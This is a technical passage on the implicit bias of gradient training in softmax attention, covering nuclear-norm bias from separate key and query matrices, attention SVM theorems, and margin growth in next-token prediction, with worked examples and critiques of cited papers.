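Real transformers train the two factors of $W$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, rather than $W$ itself. These factors can still produce any $W$ of suitable rank, so the set of possible functions is the same, but a pair with a small norm does not always multiply to the $W$ with the smallest Frobenius norm.

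The right measure is the *nuclear norm* $\lVert W\rVert_*$, the sum of the singular values of $W$. The singular value decomposition writes $W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $\Sigma$ contains the singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ on its diagonal. For any factorisation,

$$\lVert W\rVert_*=\operatorname{tr}(U^{\top}W_Q\,W_K^{\top}V)\le\lVert W_Q\rVert_F\,\lVert W_K\rVert_F\le\tfrac12\big(\lVert W_Q\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_K\rVert_F^2\big).$$

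The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, together with the fact that multiplying by $U^{\top}$ or $V^{\top}$ cannot lengthen a matrix. The choice $W_Q=U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $W_K=V\Sigma^{1/2}$ turns both inequalities into equalities, because each factor then has squared norm $\sum_i\sigma_i$. So

$$\min_{W_QW_K^{\top}=W}\ \tfrac12\big(\lVert W_Q\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_K\rVert_F^2\big)=\lVert W\rVert_*,$$

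provided that $d_k$ is at least the rank of $W$. For single numbers this is the calculation behind the trainable gain in the previous section, where a penalty on $v_i^2+g_i^2$ became a penalty on $|v_ig_i|$.

Minimising the nuclear norm favours low rank, while minimising the Frobenius norm favours spreading the weight out. Two sequences of two tokens each show the difference. Let their queries be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let the selected token minus the rejected one be $(1,0)$ in the first sequence and $(0.6,\,0.8)$ in the second. The constraints then apply to one row of $W$ each, and the solutions are

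$$W_F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_*=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Frobenius solution $W_F$ gives each query the shortest row that separates its own tokens. The nuclear solution $W_*$ uses the same row for both queries and has rank 1. Its nuclear and Frobenius norms are both 1.58, whereas those of $W_F$ are 1.90 and 1.41. Both matrices separate the training tokens by exactly 1, but they can rank new tokens differently. If a new pair of tokens differs by $(-0.2,\,1)$ and the query is $(1,0)$, the attention scores differ by $-0.2$ under $W_F$ and by $0.3$ under $W_*$, so attention favours a different token under each matrix.

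With only one query, the two norms select the same rank-1 matrix. The distinction needs at least two queries, as any real sequence provides.

### Does gradient flow find the nuclear norm?

The calculation applies to a regularisation path that constrains $\lVert W_Q\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_K\rVert_F^2$. Gradient flow has no explicit constraint, but it keeps $W_Q^{\top}W_Q-W_K^{\top}W_K$ constant. If the factors grow without bound, their sizes therefore become nearly equal, as in the factorisation that minimises the sum of squared norms. This makes a nuclear-norm bias plausible but does not prove it.

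*Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this result for special weights. The proof uses the exponential loss, a fixed output vector and equal scores for all rejected tokens in a sequence. It also assumes that $W$, divided by its smallest gap between a selected and a rejected token, converges. The initial loss must be lower than the loss when one sequence has all its attention on rejected tokens and every other sequence is perfect. Since gradient flow never raises the loss, no sequence can later have all its attention on rejected tokens. This condition on the initial loss plays the same role as the low initial loss in Lyu and Li's theorem.

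Sheen and colleagues mainly study diagonal key and query matrices, so the product $W$ is also diagonal, with entries $\beta_j=a_jb_j$, where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the key and query weights for coordinate $j$. In every coordinate, one of the two weights starts at zero and the other does not. They prove that the limit solves the attention SVM that minimises the nuclear norm over diagonal matrices. For these matrices, the nuclear norm is the sum of $|\beta_j|$.

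When keys and queries are trained separately, the gradient for $a_j$ is proportional to $b_j$ and vice versa, so a coordinate grows faster the larger it already is. Its size is roughly exponential in the accumulated gradient with respect to $\beta_j$, and a coordinate with a slightly weaker gradient becomes negligible in comparison. Under the single constraint $2\beta_1+\beta_2\ge1$, training keys and queries separately leads to the direction of $(0.5,\,0)$, whereas training $\beta$ directly leads to the direction of $(0.4,\,0.2)$.

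For general matrices, Sheen and colleagues require the weights to be aligned with the data from the start. The initial matrices must have the form

$$W_K(0)=U_K\Lambda_KV^{\top},\qquad W_Q(0)=U_Q\Lambda_QV^{\top},$$

where $\Lambda_K$ and $\Lambda_Q$ are diagonal, $V$ is a shared orthogonal matrix, and the columns of $U_K$ and $U_Q$ include the directions of the best tokens and of the queries. Gradient flow preserves this alignment, so only the diagonal entries change and the earlier proof applies. Random initial weights do not have the property. The theorem also needs $d_k$ to be at least the dimension of the tokens, while real heads usually have a much smaller $d_k$.

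The data conditions are stricter still. The best tokens of different sequences must be orthogonal to each other, and so must the queries. Each query must be parallel to the best token of its sequence, and the rejected tokens must come in pairs whose components perpendicular to the best token cancel.

Under these conditions, the Frobenius and nuclear norms have the same minimiser. Averaging the constraints of each pair leaves a lower bound on one number per sequence, the entry of $W$ that links the query direction to the best-token direction. In the corresponding bases, these numbers lie on the diagonal of a matrix, and setting each to its bound and everything else to zero minimises both norms. The general theorem therefore confirms convergence to the nuclear-norm solution but cannot show that training separate key and query matrices favours it over the Frobenius one. The diagonal theorem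 can show this, but for general weights the evidence comes mainly from simulations with random data, in which separate matrices aligned with the nuclear-norm solution and a merged matrix with the Frobenius one.

### When the choice of norm matters

A different norm on $W$ need not produce different attention. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares merged and separate key and query matrices in a Bayesian model, which starts from a probability distribution over weights and updates it with the training data. When the embedding dimension is much larger than the sequence length, both versions start from the same distribution over attention patterns, although their distributions over the product of the key and query weights differ. A short sequence has only a few attention scores, each a sum over many weights, so the details of $W$ average out.

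This result limits what one can infer from a low-rank key-query matrix. In wide models with short contexts, the factorisation could affect the weights far more than the model's behaviour. But the result describes a distribution over weights, not the limit of gradient descent, where the norms grow without bound and the solution depends on the tightest constraints. It also doesn't cover long contexts.

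Does the low-rank bias need softmax? Linear attention uses raw attention scores as weights, so the margin of sequence $i$ is

$$y_if_i=z_i\cdot W\sum_t\gamma_{it}\,x_{it},$$

which is linear in $W$. With a merged matrix, this is the linear classifier of Soudry and colleagues, and the bias towards a small Frobenius norm comes from the tail of the loss. With separate matrices, the model is homogeneous of degree 2, and the theorem of Lyu and Li leads to a KKT point of a problem whose objective is again $\lVert W_Q\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_K\rVert_F^2$. So separate keys and queries introduce the nuclear norm with or without softmax. What softmax changes is the constraints. Linear attention has one per sequence, which concerns a weighted sum of all tokens, while softmax attention has one for every rejected token.

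Softmax also lets a low-rank $W$ produce high-rank attention patterns. Lavie and colleagues study copying, where the output at each position has to be the preceding token and the first position copies the last. In linear attention, the matrix of attention scores is the attention pattern, and the pattern for copying has rank $L$ in a sequence of length $L$. Softmax can produce nearly the same pattern from scores of rank 2. If the positions are spaced evenly on a circle, the score can be $R$ times the cosine of the angle between a position and the one before the current token. For $L=10$, the correct position has score $R$ and the next-highest scores are $0.81R$, so $R\approx28$ gives the correct position 99% of the attention. The gap between the best and second-best scores shrinks like $1/L^2$, so longer sequences need much larger weights or a higher rank.

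In the experiments of Lavie and colleagues, softmax attention stayed close to uniform until the training set had about 300 sequences, then jumped to copying. Linear attention began attending to all tokens equally at a much smaller training set size, then shifted gradually towards copying as the set grew. A uniform pattern has rank 1, so learning raised the effective rank of the attention pattern in both cases, abruptly with softmax and smoothly with linear attention. Standard training with the Adam optimiser showed the same contrast. These experiments varied the amount of data, not training time, so they do not measure how the rank of $W$ changes during a run.

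A preference for low rank could also come from the shape of the set of functions that the architecture can express. Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal (2026), in *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?*, test this for lightning self-attention, a form of attention without softmax. They ask whether, for more than an exceptional set of targets, the closest expressible function has lower rank than the architecture allows. Usually it does not, except at some boundaries of the set of expressible functions. Similarly, a matrix's best approximation of rank at most $r$ has rank exactly $r$ unless the matrix itself has lower rank. Ribot and colleagues conclude that low-rank solutions must usually have another source, such as training dynamics. That fits the nuclear-norm account, although they analyse squared distance to a target function rather than classification margins.

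### From one head to a deep transformer

These theorems depend most on the assumption that the output vector is fixed. This keeps the token scores fixed, so the best token stays the best throughout training. Training the output layer together with attention changes the scores. In next-token prediction, the same context can also have several correct continuations, which makes some of the constraints conflict. The norm also depends on the optimiser, and mirror descent, for example, can lead to a different one.

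With a linear output, attention selects a single token because a weighted average of token scores is largest when all the weight is on the highest one. If a nonlinear network processes the weighted average instead, the best mixture may contain several tokens in specific proportions. The attention weights then need a finite part, which sets the proportions, and a growing part, which suppresses all other tokens. The growing part must give the selected tokens equal attention scores, or it would destroy the proportions. This suggests a modified SVM problem with equality constraints between selected tokens. In simulations with a small ReLU network as the head, adding the finite part to the modified SVM solution predicted the trained weights with an average correlation above 0.99 in the higher dimensions. These results exclude runs in which some tokens received too little attention to count as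 selected but too much to count as suppressed, and there is no proof yet that gradient descent finds this solution.

These results have inspired the conjecture that a deep transformer acts as a hierarchy of support vector machines, in which each layer separates useful tokens from useless ones and passes its selection on. However, the tokens that enter the second layer are outputs of the first, so the data of its SVM change while the first layer trains. The token scores of an early layer depend on all the layers above it, and a token may be useful to only some of the later heads. Residual connections also carry the rejected tokens forward. If all the layers below and above one head had stopped changing, and the rest of the network responded almost linearly to that head's output, the one-layer theory could describe the head's last stretch of training. Nobody has proved that a deep transformer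 reaches such a state. With query-key normalisation and a fixed gain, the attention scores cannot grow without bound, so training cannot reach the limit in which the SVM appears.

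## Training attention and the output layer together

With a fixed output vector, as in the attention SVM, training can lower the loss only by widening the gap between attention scores. If training also adjusts the output vector or the values, it can instead enlarge what the head reads from each token. Either change lowers the loss and so weakens the gradient that drives the other. The loss, the task and the layers around the head determine which margin grows and whether attention sharpens at all.

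### Values and attention scores that grow together

The simplest case is a single sequence in which every token has its own trainable attention score $a_i$ and its own trainable value. The token scores $\gamma_i$ now change during training, and the margin is $m=\sum_i s_i\gamma_i$, where $s$ is the softmax of $a$. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* works out the gradient flow for this model. Under the logistic loss, and for a target direction of length 1, it is

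$$\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}=|\ell'(m)|\,s_i,\qquad \frac{da_i}{dt}=|\ell'(m)|\,s_i\,(\gamma_i-m).$$

The more attention a token gets, the faster its token score grows. Its attention score grows when its token score is above the weighted average $m$. So if attention starts out even, the token with the highest initial token score keeps its lead, however small, and its attention weight tends to 1.

This takes a very long time, as the case of two tokens shows. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their token scores and $a$ the difference between their attention scores, with $a=0$ at the start. The equations combine to

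$$\Delta^2=\Delta_0^2+2(\cosh a-1),$$

so late in training $e^a$ is close to $\Delta^2$. Since $\Delta$ grows like $\log t$, the losing token's attention falls only like $1/(\log t)^2$. From initial token scores of 0.5 and −0.5, the leading token has 99.4% of the attention at $t=10^6$ and 99.86% at $t=10^{12}$. If the token scores had stayed at their initial values, the losing token would have been down to about one part in a million by $t=10^6$. Training the values thus slows the sharpening enormously. The margin against the label grows like $\log t$, while the gap between attention scores grows like $2\log\log t$.

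In this model, sharper attention raises the margin. For values of a given total length, the largest possible margin is proportional to the length of the vector $s$, which is 1 for one-hot attention (all weight on one token) and $1/\sqrt T$ for even attention over $T$ tokens. With 100 tokens, the values must be ten times as long under even attention to reach the same margin. But the model has a single target, so it excludes cases where two sequences require different tokens from the same head, which is the conflict that stopped the small head discussed earlier at an attention weight of ¾.

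How far attention sharpens also depends on the loss. Under squared loss, training stops once the output equals its target, and the sharpening stops with it. If two tokens start with values of zero and attention weights of 60% and 40%, the leading token has only about 64% by the time the squared loss reaches zero. On badly conditioned regression problems, training converges more slowly and attention sharpens further. The effect disappears when sigmoid or ReLU replaces softmax, because each weight then depends only on its own score and tokens are no longer compared with the average.

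Softmax attention can concentrate on a few tokens even when the task doesn't require it. In one of the paper's experiments, each input contains only words unique to its class, so any attention pattern can solve the task. A transformer with one softmax head still relied on so few tokens that changing a single one could easily flip its prediction. Adding heads and layers gradually removed this weakness because different heads settled on different tokens. Softmax attention was also more concentrated in a comparison of two 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their attention function, where softmax heads gave a much larger share of their attention to the top token than sigmoid heads did.

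### Even pairs: attention first, then the output layer

One-token solutions don't work when the label depends on how two tokens relate. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) studies two such tasks on strings of a's and b's. (A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise.) In *even pairs*, the label is +1 if the letter changes an even number of times along the string, which happens exactly when the first and last letters match. In *parity check*, the label is +1 if the string contains an even number of b's.

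The model has one attention layer and a linear output:

$$f(X)=u\cdot\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\varphi_\ell\,x_\ell,\qquad \varphi_\ell\propto\exp\!\big(x_\ell^{\top}Wx_L/\lambda\big).$$

Both $u$ and $W$ start at zero and are trained, while the divisor $\lambda$ stays fixed. The embedding has a separate coordinate for each combination of letter and position. The training set contains all strings of up to $L_{\max}$ letters, weighted so that each length has the same total weight. The loss is logistic.

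In the first step, only the strings of length 1, which are always positive, move $u$, because at every greater length each letter in each position occurs equally often with both labels. These strings give both letters in first position a token score of $\eta/4$, where $\eta$ is the step size. From the next step on, this positive score makes the model score negative strings too high. Gradient descent therefore lowers the token scores of all later positions, especially position 2, which occurs in the most strings. It also changes $W$ so that the last letter attends more to the first position if the letters match and less if they differ. By the end of this phase, the attention layer compares the first and last letters, so a linear classifier that adds the attention on position 1 and subtracts the attention on position 2 labels every string correctly.

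In the second phase, according to Huang and colleagues, $W$ moves by no more than a bounded amount while $u$ grows at least like $\log t$. Let $u^*$ be the shortest vector that gives every string a margin of 1 with attention frozen as it was at the end of the first phase. The theorem bounds the distance between the directions of $u$ and $u^*$ by $1/(6\lVert u^*\rVert)$, which guarantees each string at least five sixths of the best possible margin. It does not prove that the direction converges to that of $u^*$. The abstract gives the loss rate as $O(1/t)$, the rate for a linear classifier on fixed inputs, but the theorem proves

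$$\mathcal L_t=O\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}\lVert u^*\rVert^2}{\eta\sqrt t}\right),$$

and only up to a time $T=\lambda^{2/3}/(2^{2/3}\eta L_{\max})$.

The proof appears to have a gap. Huang and colleagues treat $\lVert u^*\rVert$ as a constant when they conclude that a large $\lambda$ makes the loss as small as desired, but $\lVert u^*\rVert$ grows at least in proportion to $\lambda$. The first phase is short enough to keep $\lVert W\rVert$ bounded, and the attention scores are divided by $\lambda$, which must be at least of order $L_{\max}^2$. The attention weights therefore end the phase within a constant multiple of $1/\lambda$ of uniform. Uniform attention cannot separate the strings, because aa and bb together contain the same letters in the same positions as ab and ba, so separating them with nearly uniform attention requires a large $u^*$. As a result, the bound on the loss at time $T$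 is far above the loss at the start of training.

The experiments are better evidence for the two phases than the theorem. With $L_{\max}=6$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=2$, the formula gives a $T$ of less than two steps, but the runs behaved as described for hundreds of steps. The loss fell quickly, the first position's token score rose while the second's and third's fell, and from about step 600 the length of $u$ grew logarithmically. In these runs the step size for $W$ dropped by a factor of $\lambda$ after 100 steps, which by itself helps to freeze attention, but the same two phases appeared with a constant step size, and also in a four-layer language model trained on Shakespeare.

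An attention layer that looks frozen may still be sharpening at the $\log\log t$ rate of the previous model. On even pairs, $\lVert u^*\rVert$ would fall to 2, its lowest possible value, if attention went entirely to position 1 in positive strings and to position 2 in negative ones. The second phase therefore maximises the output layer's margin for the attention pattern left by the first phase, and a better pattern would allow a much larger margin.

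### Parity needs several passes

This model cannot learn parity in a single pass. For a given last letter, the sign of the model's output is the sign of a sum with one term for each position, and no such sum can compute the parity of two or more other letters. Chain of thought, in which the model outputs intermediate results and takes them as input for later steps, avoids this limit by reducing parity to a series of comparisons.

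The model trained on even pairs can do this without further training. At every step it compares the first and last letters and appends an a if they match or a b if they differ, and the procedure then deletes the first letter. For example, babb becomes abba and then bbaa, and the final comparison yields b, the code for an odd number of b's. A string of $L$ letters takes $L-1$ comparisons.

Huang and colleagues also train a model that keeps the whole string and, at each step, compares its last letter with the letter at a position that moves one place to the right. They use teacher forcing, so the model is always given the correct intermediate letters during training. The gradient vanished when they trained on these strings alone, because without strings of length 1, the cancellation at the first step leaves a model that starts from zero with no gradient. Adding the even-pairs loss on shorter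 strings provided a gradient, and training then went through the same two phases. The theorem for the second phase uses the same proof as before, so it has the same gap.

### Hard selection under squared loss

If squared loss stops attention from sharpening fully when the values can adapt, attention should sharpen fully when the values are fixed. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) studies a case with fixed values. In its task, all tokens are random Gaussian vectors, the last token is correlated with a single earlier one, and the model has to output the token that followed that earlier one. Transformers solved this with two heads. The first marks each token with its predecessor, and the second, an *induction head*, finds the token whose mark matches the last token and copies it.

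For the theory, Gonon and colleagues make the last token an exact copy of the earlier one, freeze the first head and the value matrix, and train only the merged key-query matrix $W$. When the token vectors are linearly independent, their weighted average equals the target only if one token has all the weight. As in the attention SVM, no finite $W$ achieves this, so the weights must grow for the loss to reach zero. Under further conditions, $W$ converges in direction to the attention SVM solution $\hat W$ for the correct matches, and after $\tau$ steps

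$$\lVert W(\tau)\rVert_F\approx\frac{\lVert\hat W\rVert_F}{2}\,\log\tau.$$

The factor ½ arises because the loss squares the output error. If the smallest gap between the correct attention score and the others is $g$, the output error is of order $e^{-g}$ and the loss is of order $e^{-2g}$. The gap therefore grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-2g}$, which gives $g\approx\tfrac12\log\tau$. With fixed token scores and a loss whose slope stays nonzero, as in the attention SVM theorems, the rate is proportional to $e^{-g}$ and the gap grows twice as fast.

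The theorem's conditions are these:

1. The training sequences satisfy a set of geometric inequalities that rule out a finite solution and make the gaps grow in successful runs. Random Gaussian data meet them with high probability when the dimension is large compared with the number of competing tokens.
2. The loss goes to zero, and the squared gradient norms have a finite sum over training.
3. The coefficients with which the rejected tokens enter the gradient settle down late in training.
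4. The cross terms, which squaring a sum over several rejected tokens produces, become negligible.

Only the first of these is a property of the data. The others describe how the run ends, and Gonon and colleagues checked them on a single representative run. In other configurations, the cosine between $W$ and $\hat W$ generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95, an angle of 18 to 37 degrees. $W$ may still be turning slowly towards $\hat W$, since the weights grow only logarithmically, or it may be converging to another direction. The result does show that sharp attention can arise without a classification loss, but only if no mixture of tokens can match the target.

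### Embeddings that learn which tokens matter

So far, the best token has come either from the initial values or from the construction of the task. In text classification it should come from word statistics. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, keep the output vector $v$ fixed but train the token embeddings, starting from random ones. After one gradient step of size $\eta_0$, the embedding of word $s$ is approximately

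$$E_s\approx E_s^{(0)}+\frac{\eta_0}{2}\,\alpha_s\,v,$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the number of times the word occurs in positive texts minus the number in negative ones, divided by the total number of words. A word that occurs 30 times in positive texts and 10 times in negative ones, out of 1,000 words in all, has $\alpha_s=0.02$. A single step thus gives words token scores that reflect how well they predict the label.

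Wu and colleagues then freeze these embeddings and train only the classification token's embedding $p$, as in the model of Tarzanagh and colleagues. Suppose each text contains one word that occurs only in texts with the same label, while its other words are perfectly balanced between the labels. Then $p$ grows without bound. If its direction converges, the limit selects all the predictive words and is the maximum-margin direction for its selection. The limit may also select some, but not all, of the balanced words. Under a further condition, it selects none of them. Unlike the local theorem of Tarzanagh and colleagues, this theorem does not require training to start close to the solution.

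The theorem's other conditions are extreme. For ten texts of ten words, they include a first step of at least 40,000 and an embedding dimension of about $10^{89}$. The pattern also appears in settings the proof does not cover. When Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters of a two-layer model on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews, words more strongly associated with one label had larger token scores and higher attention scores.

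The mechanism depends on single words that predict the label. On even pairs, every $\alpha_s$ would be zero without the strings of length 1, and the embeddings would learn nothing from the first step.

### A task that favours even attention

Sharper attention allows a larger margin in all these tasks, but not in *transitive inference*, which Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) study in *Boule or Baguette?*. In this task, symbols form several separate chains, or branches, and a model must decide whether the first of two symbols leads to the second. The negative examples pair symbols from different branches, so the model only has to determine whether both symbols belong to the same branch. The model has one attention head followed by a two-layer ReLU network, and no information about position. One version answers immediately, while another first receives a reasoning trace that lists the rest of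 the second symbol's branch.

Tong and colleagues use a symmetry argument to conjecture that no symbol or position should receive more attention than any other. The output for each training example is a weighted average of contributions from its symbols, so putting all the attention on the largest contribution would raise the margin of the example with the smallest margin. But every symbol occurs equally often in both classes. If the output depends mostly on one symbol, another example with the same symbol and the opposite label gets almost the same output, and its margin becomes tiny or negative.

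One-hot attention provably fails for the version that answers immediately, even if the choice of token depends on the pair. Each positive pair would need at least one symbol that produces a positive output on its own, so every branch would contain such symbols. A pair of these symbols from different branches has a negative label, but the output is positive whichever symbol receives the attention.

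Between the extremes, a small calculation supports even attention. Code two branches as +1 and −1, and let the first symbol have attention weight $s$. The average $z$ is ±1 for pairs from the same branch and ±(2s−1) for the others. The ReLU network can tell them apart by computing $\alpha|z|-\beta$, and with the best $\beta$ the margin is

$$\alpha\cdot\min(s,\,1-s).$$

It is largest at $s=\tfrac12$ and zero when either symbol has all the attention. (The network has no biases, but it can build the constant $\beta$ from a component that all the symbols share.)

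Trained models matched the prediction. Tong and colleagues measured the total variation distance between learned and even attention, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. For two tokens, it is 0 if attention is even and 0.5 if it is one-hot. Over 1,000 examples, the distance was very close to zero at all positions in the model with reasoning traces, and fairly close to zero in the model that answers immediately. This agrees with the margin argument but does not prove it, since attention is already nearly even at initialisation, and little in training may have pushed it to change. The hidden weights provide separate evidence, because units with positive output weights mostly responded to whole branches with the same sign, which is the structure Tong and colleagues derived for the maximum-margin solution.

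Even pairs and transitive inference both require the model to decide whether two symbols match. Sharp attention gives the larger margin on even pairs, and evenly spread attention gives the larger margin in transitive inference, because the two models can make the comparison in different places. On even pairs the output layer is linear, so attention has to compare the symbols, and the embeddings record position, so the output layer can detect where attention went. In transitive inference, the value of a symbol does not reveal its position, but the ReLU network can compare two symbols if attention passes on both. Margin maximisation therefore does not always favour sharp attention, which raises the margin when one token can carry the answer to the layers above but lowers it when those layers need several tokens at once.

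## Conflicting next tokens and limited training time

The margin theorems assume that a network can get every training example right and that training then goes on forever. Language model training meets neither condition. The same text can continue in different ways, so no model can predict every next token with certainty, and a pretraining run may end after about 100,000 steps.

### A loss with a floor

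Suppose the same context (the text before the token to predict) occurs four times in a training set, followed three times by token a and once by token b. The model computes the same scores each time, so if one of these tokens scores higher, the examples followed by the other have negative margins. The smallest margin over the training set therefore cannot be positive, whatever the weights.

For each context, let $\hat p$ be the observed distribution of next tokens and $q$ the model's prediction. Averaged over the training set, the cross-entropy loss is

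$$\mathcal L=\mathcal H+\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\Vert\,q).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ of the observed frequencies does not depend on the weights. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between $\hat p$ and $q$ and is never negative. In the example, $\mathcal H$ is 0.562, so training cannot bring the loss below that value.

Lyu and Li's theorem applies once the loss summed over all examples is below $\ln2\approx0.69$. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes pretraining a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The model's final training loss was about 2.60 per token, or roughly $10^{12}$ summed over all tokens.

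A passage of a thousand tokens usually occurs only once in a corpus, so the observed distribution of the next token puts all its probability on one token, and a large enough model could in principle memorise every such continuation. But *OPEN-1B* read no document twice, and its loss on held-out text was 2.58, about the same as on the training text, so it was not on course to memorise them. In a single pass over fresh text, the relevant lower limit on the loss is the entropy of the language itself. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, take 1.69 per token as an upper limit for this entropy, from an earlier fit to the losses of large models.

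### Seen and unseen continuations

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, replaces the classical theorem with one that allows for the floor. Each distinct context $j$ has a fixed vector $h_j$, and training adjusts only the output vectors $w_z$, one per token, which form the rows of a matrix $W$. The score of token $z$ is $w_z\cdot h_j$. Call a token *seen* after a context if it follows that context at least once in the training data. Two conditions on the data let the loss approach $\mathcal H$:

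1. *Compatibility*: some $W$ satisfies $(w_z-w_{z'})\cdot h_j=\log(\hat p_{j,z}/\hat p_{j,z'})$ for all tokens $z,z'$ seen after context $j$, and for every $j$.
2. *Separability*: some $W$ gives all tokens seen after a context equal scores there, and scores at least 1 higher than those of every unseen token.

Compatibility lets the model match the relative frequencies of the observed tokens with finite weights. But softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the scores of unseen tokens must fall without bound relative to those of the observed tokens. This can happen without changing the relative frequencies because the separability condition gives the observed tokens equal scores.

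Under both conditions, gradient descent with a small constant step drives the loss to $\mathcal H$, and late in training

$$W\approx W^*+R\,\hat W,\qquad R\to\infty.$$

The finite component $W^*$ solves the compatibility equations, and training determines it uniquely within the subspace that those equations constrain. The diverging component $\hat W$ is the smallest-norm matrix that meets the separability condition, so it solves a support vector machine problem with a margin between seen and unseen continuations.

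Take a vocabulary of a, b and c and a single context with $h=1$, so that the three weights are simply the three scores. Let the observed frequencies be ¾, ¼ and 0. Compatibility requires $w_a-w_b=\log3$, which gives $W^*=(0.549,\,-0.549,\,0)$. The shortest vector with $w_a=w_b\ge w_c+1$ is $\hat W=(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,-\tfrac23)$. Gradient flow changes each score at the rate $\hat p-q$. Starting from zero, a and b soon settle into their ratio of 3 to 1, and after that

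$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\tfrac32\,q_c\approx0.65\,e^{-R},\qquad R\approx\log(0.65\,t).$$

At $t=1{,}000$ the scores are about $(2.71,\,1.61,\,-4.32)$, and the predicted probabilities are 75%, 25% and 0.07%. The predictions are almost perfect, but the weight vector is still 8° from its limiting direction, and at $t=10^{12}$ it is still 2° away.

The limiting direction also omits the frequencies, since any positive multiple of $\hat W$ gives a and b the same probability. The small attention head discussed earlier had the same problem.

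With several contexts, $\hat W$ depends on the angles between them. In an illustration by Thrampoulidis with three contexts and five tokens, the output vector of a token that follows only one context points almost along that context, while the vector of a token that follows two contexts lies between them. How often a token follows a context doesn't affect this geometry, so a single misprint can change the margin problem by turning an unseen token into a seen one.

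Both conditions hold if the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. *OPEN-1B* has 2,048 dimensions for hundreds of billions of contexts. The theorem keeps the context vectors fixed, but a deep network can also adjust them, so it may not need as many dimensions.

### Token graphs in self-attention

The key-query matrix of an attention layer can split in the same way. In *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) train only this matrix, $W$, in a one-layer model whose values are the token embeddings. Each token's fixed output vector has inner product 1 with that token's embedding and 0 with every other token's embedding. The predicted probability of a token therefore equals the attention on it, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the attention on the correct next token. This setup requires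 the next token to already occur in the sequence.

Li and colleagues summarise the data in *token-priority graphs*, one for each possible last token. For every training sequence that ends in that token, they draw an arrow from the correct next token to each token in the sequence. A *strongly connected component* is a group of tokens in which you can get from any token to any other by following the arrows. Tokens in the same component have no strict order of priority.

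Suppose the training data contain "a b d" four times, followed by a three times and by b once, and "b c d" once, followed by b. Both sequences end in d. Arrows run in both directions between a and b, from each of them to d, and from b to c, so the components are {a, b}, {c} and {d}.

The margin problem is to find the $W$ with the smallest Frobenius norm that gives equal attention scores to tokens in the same component. Where an arrow leads from one token to another and no path leads back, the first token must score at least 1 higher. If the embeddings are orthogonal unit vectors, the solution gives a and b a score of ½ and c and d a score of −½. The part of $W$ along this solution grows without bound, so attention ends up entirely on a and b, which Li and colleagues call *hard retrieval*. The finite part keeps a's score $\log3$ above b's, so when both are present they receive ¾ and ¼ of the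 attention. This is *soft composition*, with the same numbers as the linear example.

The graph also determines which token the layer attends to when a sequence combines tokens that never appeared together in training. For example, no training sequence contained both a and c, but in the new sequence "a c d" the layer attends to a, because a shares a component with b and b has priority over c.

Under these assumptions the loss is convex in $W$, and Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to this solution from any starting point. In 100 random problems with six tokens, the correlation between the trained weights and the predicted direction averaged 0.987 after 4,000 normalised steps. With more general output vectors and either squared loss or cross-entropy, the weights agreed better with a local solution built from the tokens that training happened to select.

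Real language models are far from meeting these conditions. The output vectors need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, and *OPEN-1B* has 128,256 tokens. More data can also reduce the role of margin maximisation, because a large corpus creates many cycles in the graphs. After a common last token such as "the", almost any two frequent words will each have been the correct next token in some sequence that contained the other. If all tokens merge into one component, no strict priorities remain and nothing drives the weights to infinity.

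### How long the late phase takes

Even when the data allow a margin to grow, it grows slowly. In a homogeneous network of degree $M$, the weight norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/M}$, so doubling the norm multiplies $\log t$ by $2^M$. For a two-layer network, $M=2$, and a norm reached after $10^4$ steps doubles after $10^{16}$ steps. At 28 seconds per step, the median in the main stage of *OPEN-1B*, that would take about 9 billion years. For the residual network of degree 5 discussed earlier, the same doubling would take $10^{128}$ steps.

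Between step 10,000 and the end of the *OPEN-1B* run at step 80,957, $\log t$ rose by 23%. Over the same steps, the weight norm of a homogeneous network of degree 2 would grow by 11% and its unnormalised margin by 23%.

These numbers support the pessimistic view that late-phase theory describes a limit that large models never come near. A more hopeful view is that the drift towards the limit matters more than the limit itself, and may be visible early. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, takes this second view and treats the margin theorems as predictions of a rough pattern to look for in modern models, in which the normalised margin keeps rising after the training error reaches zero. In language-model pretraining the error never reaches zero, so the evidence has to come from other quantities, such as weight norms and the sharpness of attention.

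Attention, at least, can become sharp within a realistic training time. Putting 99% of it on one of a thousand tokens requires attention scores that span at least 11.5, twice the minimum gain of 5.75 calculated earlier for normalised queries and keys. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) derives the same bound for attention scores in general. A gap that grows like $\log t$ reaches 11.5 after about $10^5$ steps, roughly the length of the *OPEN-1B* run.

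### Weight norms in trained transformers

An early measurement of norm growth seemed to fit the theory. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) examined 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The weight norm grew in proportion to $\sqrt t$, and the direction of the weights barely changed from one checkpoint to the next.

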